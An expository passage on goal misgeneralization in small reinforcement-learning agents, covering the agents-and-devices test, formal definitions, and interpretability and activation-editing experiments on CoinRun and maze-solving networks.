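*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes making such assumptions explicit by writing them as probabilities. It compares describing a system as a device, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which is defined by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is one or the other, based only on its behaviour.

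Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in an episode. The probability of that trajectory under the agent description is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R),

where the sum is over a list of possible rewards R, η_agt(R) is the probability given to each one beforehand, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce the trajectory. The device description has the same form,

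p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d),

where the sum is over a list of input-output rules d. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule also gives a probability for each candidate goal, in proportion to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, using scripted trajectories rather than ones from trained networks. The candidate goals were to reach each accessible square, all equally likely, plus the intended goal. They modelled goal pursuit as a policy that heads for its square but moves at random a fraction ε of the time, averaged over ε from 0 to 1. The devices were rules that choose a move based on the kind of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), with the same allowance for random moves. Four kinds of square and four moves give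 only 256 such rules.

| Scripted policy | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training: takes the shortest path to a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing: goes to the old square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incapable: moves at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

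The scores are negative logarithms, so a lower score means a description makes the trajectory more probable, and a difference of 1 changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7. For the misgeneralizing policy, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means the agent description makes its behaviour about 8 million times more probable. The policy's reward is low because the goal has moved, so it meets the definition of goal misgeneralization.

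A description's score rises with how much it leaves to chance. Singling out one of at most 400 squares as the goal adds about 6 units, and most of the moves then follow from that goal. A random move in one of four directions adds about 1.4 units, so 50 random moves, the most the incapable policy can make, add about 69. The policy's device score is almost exactly that, so the device description captures hardly any pattern in its movements. Its agent score is slightly worse, at 72, so the policy counts as a device.

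### What the test takes for granted

The agents-and-devices test gives a definite answer because it allows very few planners, so it doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Under the test, a policy must either pursue a listed goal with random errors or follow a listed rule. Of the accounts of "go right", the maximizer would count as an agent and the planner that ignores its reward would count as a device. The minimizer and the maximizer with a blind spot are excluded because the test does not allow for goal-seekers with systematic errors.

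The test's result also depends on the list of candidate goals. In the grid world, every candidate goal is to reach a single square. No such goal fits a mouse that patrols between two corners, so however well the mouse patrolled, the test would classify it as either a device or a very error-prone seeker of some square.

The same difficulty arises with CoinRun. One could describe the agent as pursuing the right-hand end, or as following a rule such as "hold right, and jump when something is in the way". If the list of devices included that rule and gave it a high enough prior probability, the device description could score higher than the agent description, and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would then not meet the formal definition. Langosco and colleagues ran the calculation only in the grid world. For each trained agent, they proposed a plausible proxy goal and acknowledged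 that others might also explain the behaviour, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall.

"Agents and Devices" says that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the test's calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. It also calls the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, because systems made of several agents don't fit it naturally.

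A favourable result is at most evidence for a behavioural split, not evidence about the network's internals. The test would classify the mouse that looks up its moves in a table as an agent, although no part of the table holds its goal.

Other formal tests can give a different result. *Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Most reinforcement-learning agents would change their policy only if someone retrained them, and on this account the training process is an agent. A finished CoinRun network, whose weights no longer change, seems not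 to be an agent by itself, for the same reason as the thermostat.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on prior choices is unavoidable. The paper defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argues that agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference. If this is right, a result such as "0.9999 agent" is incomplete without the lists of goals and devices used to produce it.

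### Capability relative to a utility function

More recent definitions build the goal into the measure of capability. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, and they also give a general definition of goal misgeneralization. They define an agent as a function Γ that returns a policy for each distribution σ. A distribution is a way of setting up the environment, such as "coin at the end" or "coin at random". A utility function U scores the outcomes.

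An agent is robustly capable with respect to a utility function U on a set of distributions S if its policy Γ(σ) maximises expected U for every σ in S. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and another utility function Ũ if both have the same optimal policies for every σ in S. In the CoinRun training levels, U might reward getting the coin and Ũ might reward reaching the right-hand end.

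On this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable with respect to U in training but, on new distributions, does very badly by U while being robustly capable with respect to some other utility Ũ. Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguity makes this possible. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U on every training distribution. If training may produce any agent that is optimal for U on those distributions, it may produce this one, which fails by U as soon as the two utilities diverge.

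Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare distinguishing levels, this shows that misgeneralization can happen, but not that it will. Real training may be more likely to produce one of the tied agents than another, as it was when extra input grids made the dish a more likely target than the cheese.

In these definitions, capability is always relative to some U. "The agent kept its capability and changed its goal" therefore means that it was optimal for U and is now optimal for Ũ. The definitions include no capability that stays the same while the goal changes. The CoinRun count of capability failures also defines incompetence relative to two targets, the coin and the end of the level.

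Without a restriction on Ũ, the definition also includes too much. Suppose an agent always gets the coin in training but freezes at the start of the level whenever the coin has been moved. Most people would call that a capability failure. But the agent is optimal for a utility function that rewards getting the coin when it is at the end of the level and standing still when it is anywhere else. This utility function agrees with the original on every training level. Excluding it requires deciding which utility functions count as genuine goals, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

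Taken literally, the definition also excludes real agents, because trained CoinRun agents sometimes die and so aren't optimal. Elsewhere in the paper, Friedl and colleagues give a looser measure, in which an agent passes a capability threshold if its regret stays below a fixed limit on every distribution. Regret also depends on the utility function.

Part of an agent's capability may still not depend on its goal. An agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level must both cope with the same pits and saws. Friedl and colleagues draw on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes a version of this idea precise. According to the theorem, as an agent approaches optimal behaviour under every change to its environment, its internal model of how the environment works must approach the true one. Two such agents with different goals would then have nearly the same model of the world,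 which would be a shared capability.

However, the theorem covers only decisions that affect the agent's utility directly, without changing anything in the environment that the utility depends on. This includes a forecaster scored on weather predictions but excludes a mouse in a maze, because every step changes the mouse's position and therefore its distance from the cheese.

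## Inside CoinRun networks: actor, critic and obstacle detectors

If a CoinRun network has a goal, the critic is the natural place to look for it, because a goal should rank situations as better or worse and the critic estimates how good each picture the agent sees is. The actor learned from those estimates, so it might have picked up the same ranking.

### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimate for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage. Like the actor, the critic had learned to favour the end of the level over the coin.

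The researchers made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and saws showed up occasionally. The maps are crude, and the direction of an effect was often hard to understand (a saw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate), so the researchers relied only on its size. They concluded that the wall appears to matter more to the critic than the coin, though the coin may still matter somewhat.

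A high estimate from the critic at the end wall is a wrong prediction of reward, which is different from a wrong goal. Training adjusts the critic to predict reward, and an agent that has left the coin behind gets none at the wall. An accurate critic's estimate would drop as soon as the agent ran past the coin for good, even if the agent reliably went on to the wall. The critic's ranking can therefore reveal the agent's target only if the actor and critic have learned the same error.

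### Through the end wall

Langosco's team checked this by making the end wall permeable. During training, the agent could not pass the wall, so "go to the wall" and "go right" required the same moves. If the actor pursued whatever the critic rated highest, the agent should stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through.

In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In the episode that Langosco and colleagues present as typical, the critic's estimate peaks around step 35, when the character is just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the agent keeps going. They call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic favours the wall over the coin, and the actor, which learned from the critic, favours moving right over the wall. A mismatch between actor and critic could misdirect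 an agent even if its critic valued the coin correctly.

This counts against the idea that the network stores a single goal that both the actor and the critic depend on. If that goal were to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there. If it were to get as far right as possible, the critic's estimate should have kept rising past the wall.

However, the actor could have a goal that the critic doesn't use. Both outputs are also hard to interpret on the far side of the wall, which the agent never saw in training. The critic's estimate may fall there just because the picture is unfamiliar. The actor never had to learn to stop or turn back, because training episodes ended when the agent got the coin at the wall. Without that skill, even an agent whose goal was the wall would keep running. The experiment shows that the critic is a poor guide to the actor's target, but it doesn't show what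 that target is or whether the network represents it anywhere.

### How much the two outputs share

According to the appendix of the 2022 paper, the actor and critic are separate feedforward networks on top of one shared convolutional network. Both receive the same processed image, so they can differ only in what they compute from it.

Sharing even more of the network would not force them to agree. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a CoinRun network whose outputs separate only at the last layer. That layer turns 512 numbers, h, into one value estimate and nine action scores, one for each action in their version of the game. Apart from constants,

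V = w·h and score(a) = u_a·h,

where w and each u_a are separate lists of 512 weights. Suppose that passing through a wall changes h by Δh. The value estimate then changes by w·Δh, and the score of action a by u_a·Δh. The first change can be a large drop while "right" still has the highest score.

There is also reason to expect the actor and critic to rely on different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the Procgen games with PPO and two related algorithms. The actor and critic shared a network in some agents and had separate networks in others. They then measured how much knowing a network's internal features reduces uncertainty about facts of the game, and vice versa, a quantity called mutual information.

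With PPO, the separate critic's features carried 35% more information than the shared features about which training level the agent was in, while the separate actor's carried 20% less. The actor's features carried 23% more information than the shared features about which action had led from one picture to the next, and the critic's carried 48% less.

Garcin and colleagues explain this with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The agent can choose correctly if it knows whether the current part is defective, but to predict its total reward it also needs to know how many parts are left. Similarly, in CoinRun the next jump depends on the pit ahead, while the expected reward depends partly on how much of the level remains, and the end wall indicates that the level is nearly over. This could explain why the critic responds to the wall while the actor just keeps moving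 right, without either storing a goal. But it is only a possible explanation, since Garcin and colleagues measured information and did not test what the agents pursued.

Even with separate networks, the critic affected what the actor learned, though only through its estimates during training. The separate actor's features carried 37% more information about future reward than the shared features did. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's estimates led the agent into situations where the pictures contained more of this information, while the fraction that the actor extracted hardly changed.

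### Detectors for coins, saws and enemies

Hilton's team trained their network for about 2 billion steps on the original CoinRun, which differs slightly from the Procgen version. Two small squares in the top left of the picture show the character's speed, because the network has no memory from which to work it out. The team used only five convolutional layers, which concentrated the recognizable features in the third layer.

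To find the important features in that layer, they measured how much each activation contributed to the critic's estimate. Let a be the layer's activations for a given picture, and F(a) the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The contribution of activation a_i is

a_i · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_i)(αa) dα.

In effect, this raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up the part of the change in the estimate due to a_i. The contributions sum to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then looked for combinations of channels that accounted for most of these contributions, and checked which parts of the screen activated each combination most strongly.

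Several combinations had recognizable functions, such as detecting saws, coins or enemies moving left. Since the coin is the only reward, Hilton and colleagues read the critic's estimate as the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for delay. Coins usually raised this estimate, while saws and enemies lowered it. In one case it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

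This critic therefore seems to respond to coins, unlike the one in the 950-image experiment. But in ordinary levels it is hard to separate the coin's effect from the wall's, because a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give the example of an estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. The coin detector also responds to the speed display when the character is moving right at full speed.

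The researchers who had moved the coin when testing their own agents also tried this network on levels with the coin moved, and it ignored the coin as their agents had. So a network can have a coin detector that influences its critic and still not pursue the coin. However, the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed display, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.

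### Blinding the agent to one hazard

Hilton and colleagues tested their reading of the network by editing its weights, so that later layers would no longer receive the signal from a particular detector. Let v be a list of 32 numbers that gives the weight of each channel in the detector. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of the incoming signal that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Each detector consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit roughly amounts to disconnecting that channel.

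They made one network blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on levels where the saws were invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels each network failed, grouped by what the agent hit.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
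| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made failures from saws about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. The agent still completed about 87% of levels, so it could still jump, dodge enemies and get to the end. The second edit was a little less precise because it also increased failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Removing one skill left the rest of the agent's behaviour largely intact.

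The researchers chose these detectors for their effect on the critic's estimate, but removing them also changed the actor's behaviour. The actor and critic therefore seem to use some of the same information about obstacles. However, the permeable-wall experiment, which used a different network, suggests they can favour different targets.

The edit only partly blinded the network to saws. With truly invisible saws, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of saws, far more than the edited network's 12.76%. Repeating the edit raised blindness to at most about 50% by this measure before the agent's other abilities suffered. Even a skill as simple as detecting saws must therefore involve more than one channel.

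These results provide some evidence for half of a structural split between goal and capability. Some weights that the agent's capability depends on can be changed without altering where it goes, at least in levels with the coin in its usual place. The other half would require weights that determine where the agent goes without affecting its skills, which the edits didn't test because they covered only hazards. Removing the coin and wall detectors would be a useful further test. If the agent still ran right, its course would not depend on those signals, and "go right" might be a default built into the actor.

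Even the hazard edits can be interpreted in more than one way. Calling the edited agent "blind" treats the detector as part of its capability. But the same signal also lowers the critic's estimate, so one could say the edit removed the agent's aversion to saws. An agent that can't see saws and one that is indifferent to them would both run into them, so the failure rates alone can't show which interpretation is right. Blindness is the more natural description, because the detector is in an early layer and responds to what saws look like.

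### Why a target may be harder to find than a saw

Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorized colour patterns, while later layers responded to mixtures of objects. They suggested that features become interpretable when the training levels vary enough in the relevant respect, which they call the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies where objects are, and the interpretable features detect objects and their locations.

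To test the hypothesis, Hilton's team trained pairs of networks on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and had two researchers judge whether the networks' features were interpretable. With 100 training levels, the networks completed 62% to 64% of test levels, and the researchers judged 4% to 53% of features interpretable. With 100,000, the networks completed about 99% of test levels, and the researchers judged 70% to 96% of features interpretable. The team still considers the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on. The researchers also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear.

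If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary CoinRun network may not have an interpretable signal for its target, the coin. The network needs to detect saws because their positions vary between levels. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so the network never needs to represent it separately from that end. A network trained with the coin in random places would be more likely to have such a signal.

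Little interpretability research on CoinRun seems to have followed. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of agent in the game, using attribution maps and reconstructions of the images from the networks' internal features. These methods can suggest what a network responds to, but not what the agent would do if that response were removed. Other researchers have studied different Procgen games. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target*, for example, applies the design with five convolutional layers to Heist, in which an agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order.

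## Inside the maze network: finding and editing the cheese signal

A network trained with the coin always at the right-hand end may never form a separate signal for the coin. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined is a better place to look for a target signal, because the cheese's position varied during training, though only within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. It is one of 15 maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, which differ in the size of this region. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares.

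### Which way the mouse turns

In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where the routes split the decision square. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes with no decision square and mazes with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, even though the researchers had picked this network because it misgeneralizes.

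To see what the choice depends on, they used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. Three of the 11 features they tried had a stable effect, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was larger. The table shows how often the regression correctly predicted the outcome on mazes that weren't used to fit it.

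| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

With all three features, the share of wrong predictions falls from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because the mouse draws its moves at random from the network's probabilities.

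The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most to whether the mouse goes for the cheese. In one maze from Mini and colleagues' original post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another, it doesn't make even a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

The straight-line distance from the decision square is the most surprising of the three features. A mouse that maximized its discounted reward would respond only to the number of steps, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues infer that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close, but the evidence is fairly weak. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and leaving out either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance did not help in some of the regressions.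 The researchers also fitted the three features to 13 of the 15 networks. Steps to the cheese and distance from the corner had the expected effect in all 13, but the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze's layout determines which one it follows. A commenter on the original post points out that neither "cheese" nor "corner" describes what training produced. Reaching the top-right region doesn't earn the reward, because the mouse must still find the cheese there, but the mouse often goes to that region even when the cheese is elsewhere. In some mazes it doesn't find the cheese and settles in a dead end well short of the corner.

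These statistics don't explain why the mouse so often fails to reach distant cheese. The mouse may detect the cheese and head for the corner anyway, or the network may detect cheese only in familiar places.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network does detect the cheese in unfamiliar places. Mini and colleagues looked at the layer of 128 channels about halfway through the network. They moved the cheese around a maze and identified, by eye, 11 channels whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. Setting all of channel 55 to zero slightly but consistently weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and had no other visible effect.

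The network tracks cheese throughout the maze, even though it was trained with cheese only in one corner. This is probably because the network is convolutional, so a cheese detector that forms in the corner also works everywhere else. No similar feature of the design guarantees that the mouse will go to the cheese once the network has detected it.

A channel that tracks the cheese might also carry other information, such as the position of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling: they ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and pasted them into the network while it processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, pasting from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Pasting from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if its own cheese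 had moved.

Across 200 mazes, pasting from a maze with cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. These channels therefore mostly contribute the location of the cheese, though the 11% shows that they contribute something else too.

Another measure gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square. They ran the same test on 11 other channels chosen at random.

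| Channels pasted in | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is elsewhere. But if they carried only its location, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is larger than the figures for the other channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. An average over all squares can also hide a large change at a few forks, and forks determine where the mouse ends up.

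### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the network gets the cheese's location from these channels, writing a false location into them should send the mouse somewhere else. To test this, the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5 and let the network finish its computation. Its position in the 16 by 16 grid corresponds to a place in the maze. Real cheese usually produces a value of about 0.6 there, so the edit is roughly nine times as strong as the natural signal.

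After the edit, the mouse often found its way around the walls to the chosen place instead of going to the real cheese. Sometimes it didn't go there, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese.

To measure the effect across the whole maze, Mini and colleagues took the direct route from the start to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

P = ( π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) )^(1/t),

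where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses move a at square s, and t is the number of steps. The root makes short and long routes comparable. They removed the cheese from the maze for this test, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and averaged the results. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one activation in channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the 11 channels, with a lower value of 1.0.

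These numbers are not success rates. If every move on a 20-step route had probability 0.695, the mouse would walk the whole route without a wrong move less than once in 1,000 attempts. It might still get there after some wandering, which the measure ignores. The measure can also overstate success. Suppose 19 of the 20 moves have probability 0.95, but the mouse turns the right way at the one important fork only 1% of the time. The score is then about 0.76, higher than either average, even though the mouse nearly always goes somewhere else.

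In a reply under the original post, the researchers estimated that editing about 11 activations in the largest mazes would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. They described this as an off-the-cuff estimate, without statistics behind it.

The paper's later measurements also show that the further a square lies from the route between the start and the top-right corner, the less likely the edited mouse is to go there. Squares far from that route are harder to reach even without an edit, so Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit does pull the mouse towards the chosen square, but in much of the maze the pull is too weak to overcome the mouse's tendency to head for the top right.

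Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more than either edit. The researchers conclude that the network has other mechanisms for pursuing cheese outside the 11 channels. Even real cheese often fails to attract the mouse when the cheese is far from the corner, so the editing method doesn't explain all of the difficulty in steering the mouse. Resampling had a similar limit. When the pasted activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went there, but when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, it usually still went to the top right.

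In training, the layers after the edited one received cheese signals only from the top-right region, so they may have learned to act well only on those signals. If so, editing the network can set a destination, but the later layers work well for only a limited set of destinations.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They call this list of 32,768 numbers the cheese vector. They then changed the activations at every later step to

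A′ = A + αc,

where A is the layer's normal activations, c is the cheese vector, and α is −1 to subtract the vector or +1 to add it.

At the starting square, subtracting the vector must have the same effect as removing the cheese, because it restores exactly the activations that the network would have without the cheese. This isn't guaranteed at other squares, where the mouse's own position changes the activations, but the subtraction worked throughout the maze. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so general damage does not explain the cheese vector's effect.

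Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This counts against the researchers' first idea, that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, because adding it should then have strengthened that motivation. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, but adding it would change little because the network already detects the cheese there.

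This explanation makes two predictions, and both mostly hold. The first is that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place. It does, as long as the two cheese positions are within about two squares of each other. The second is that subtracting the vector should produce the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image. It often does, though the behaviour differs in a few mazes.

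The pattern is reversed for the top-right corner. Grietzer had observed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when an open path leads to the extreme corner of the picture. Smaller mazes don't reach that corner, because the game surrounds them with solid wall. Turner, who supervised the study, built a second vector by opening a path to the corner, running the network with and without the path, and taking the difference. Adding this vector in the original maze made the mouse go to the top right more often, including in mazes where it normally stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain.

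One simple explanation is that the second vector also affects what the network detects. Because it comes from two pictures that differ only in their walls, it may signal that the way to the corner is open. In a maze with no such path, adding the vector gives the network new information, but subtracting it has nothing to remove. The reverse is true of the cheese vector, because the cheese is already there. Mini and colleagues instead hypothesize that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. Their results don't settle which explanation is right. If the vector raised this priority, though, subtracting it should make the mouse less inclined to go to the corner, and it doesn't.

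Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and also attracted it more strongly to the corner. Turner found that the top-right vector often transferred between mazes, but that one from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Subtracting the cheese vector also worked in the other networks from the same set, except the one trained with cheese always in the corner square, a network that never goes out of its way for cheese.

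Mini and colleagues found channels that hold the location of the cheese, but none that hold the location of the corner, the target that makes this network an example of goal misgeneralization. The corner was in the same place in every training maze, so the network could learn to go there without representing its position as a variable. The tendency to go there may be spread across the weights, as it is across the table entries of the imaginary mouse that looks up its moves.

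### From a location to a direction

Between the middle layer and the output, the network has to combine the location of the cheese with the positions of the walls to choose a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up project on the same network, compared activations in the last convolutional layer for two mazes. The mazes differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Several channels responded very differently to the two. For example, channel 121 had high values when the mouse should go up, and channel 73 had high values when it should go right.

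The project then selected 25 by 25 mazes in which the mouse was at the decision square and the activations of channel 121 added up to more than 30. It used 1,000 such mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere.

| Location of the cheese | Way to the cheese is up | Mouse's likeliest route is up |
|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 95.1% |

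In both cases, a high value in channel 121 causes the last layers to make going up more likely. But when the cheese is in an unfamiliar place, the channel often has high values when up leads to the corner, so the error has already occurred by the time the signal reaches the channel's layer.

The researchers set the channel to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes, with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, to test whether it causes the mouse to go up. Without retraining, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. But the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so these mazes favoured the edit. In mazes where the route leads up, the same edit would probably make the mouse worse at finding its way.

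Channel 121 mixes goal and capability, so it doesn't fit a structural split between them. A signal to go up depends on both where the mouse is heading and where the walls are. The project's hypothesis is that many such components each push the network towards a move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up the pushes. If that is right, this network has no single point at which it selects a goal and then plans a route to it.

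### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The edits to channel 55 come close to showing an interventional split. Hilton and colleagues' edits to CoinRun networks could only remove a skill, whereas these send the mouse to a new place, and it still finds its way around the walls. The channel 55 edits also show that the network uses the cheese signal as a target. If the network had instead used the cheese as a landmark for locating the top right, as it could have in training, false and conflicting cheese locations could have seriously impaired the mouse's navigation, as Mini and colleagues note.

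A reader of the original post questioned whether the edit changes a goal. The researchers had called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader thought the channel was at least as likely to encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, because that belief should change when the cheese moves. On this view, the edited mouse still wants cheese but is wrong about where to find it.

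A car programmed to find the nearest petrol station shows the difference. Moving the station on the car's map changes where the car goes but not its instructions. Editing the map can only send the car to places where a petrol station might be. It can't make the car search for a hospital or avoid petrol stations.

One of the two researchers who replied pointed out that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel seems to start a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If the channels only recorded where the cheese is, the network would not need several versions with different effects on behaviour.

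The other researcher argued that the objection expects too much of the word "motivation", because any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not motivations. Each part, examined closely, will always seem only to record a fact. The researcher used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which depends on where the cheese is when there is any. Changing the location that this part receives is therefore one way to change the motivation.

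The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts, but replied that editing beliefs gives poor control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would get it to, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. An edit to its values, if it has any in a form that someone can edit, would be more dependable. The researcher agreed about the limits of this sort of control, and said that the aim of the work was mainly to understand how motivations are structured. (Some alignment proposals do depend on such control.)

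The evidence from the cheese vector favours the reader's interpretation. Grietzer's explanation, that subtracting the vector hides the cheese, is about perception, and the paper says the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location. The first reply shows that the channels have different roles, but a network could use several detectors for the same object in different ways. The second reply is reasonable as a definition, but it makes the interventional split easier to satisfy. Mirroring the picture would redirect the imaginary mouse with the table, but that changes only the input and doesn't count as changing the mouse's goal. If writing to channel 55 is equivalent to painting the cheese somewhere else in the picture, it doesn't count as changing the network's goal either.

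However, the distinction between "the cheese is here" and "go here" may not apply to this network. During training, the network used the cheese's location only to go there, so the two always had the same consequences and nothing in training favored representing them separately. The network also didn't need an activation that meant "cheese is the thing to pursue", because that preference never changed and could be stored in the weights.

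### How to tell the two apart

A belief should be useful for more than one purpose, so an experiment could train a network that needs the location of the cheese both to approach it and to avoid it. In mazes with grey walls, reaching the cheese would earn the reward. In mazes with red walls, touching it would end the episode with a penalty, and the reward would be at an exit that the mouse can reach by two routes. After training, the researchers would look for channels that track the cheese and write a false location into them.

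In a grey maze, both interpretations predict that the mouse will go to the false location, but in a red maze their predictions differ. If the channels encode where the cheese is, a false location on one route to the exit should make the mouse take the other route. If they encode where to go, the mouse should still head for the false location.

The network might also have a separate signal for whether to approach or avoid the cheese. If editing that signal made the mouse seek cheese in a red maze without changing the cheese-tracking channels, this would be a much clearer case of changing a goal while leaving beliefs about the cheese alone. A sceptic could still say that the edit changes a belief about the colour of the walls. Researchers could test this by checking whether the mouse still used the colour correctly for an unrelated choice.

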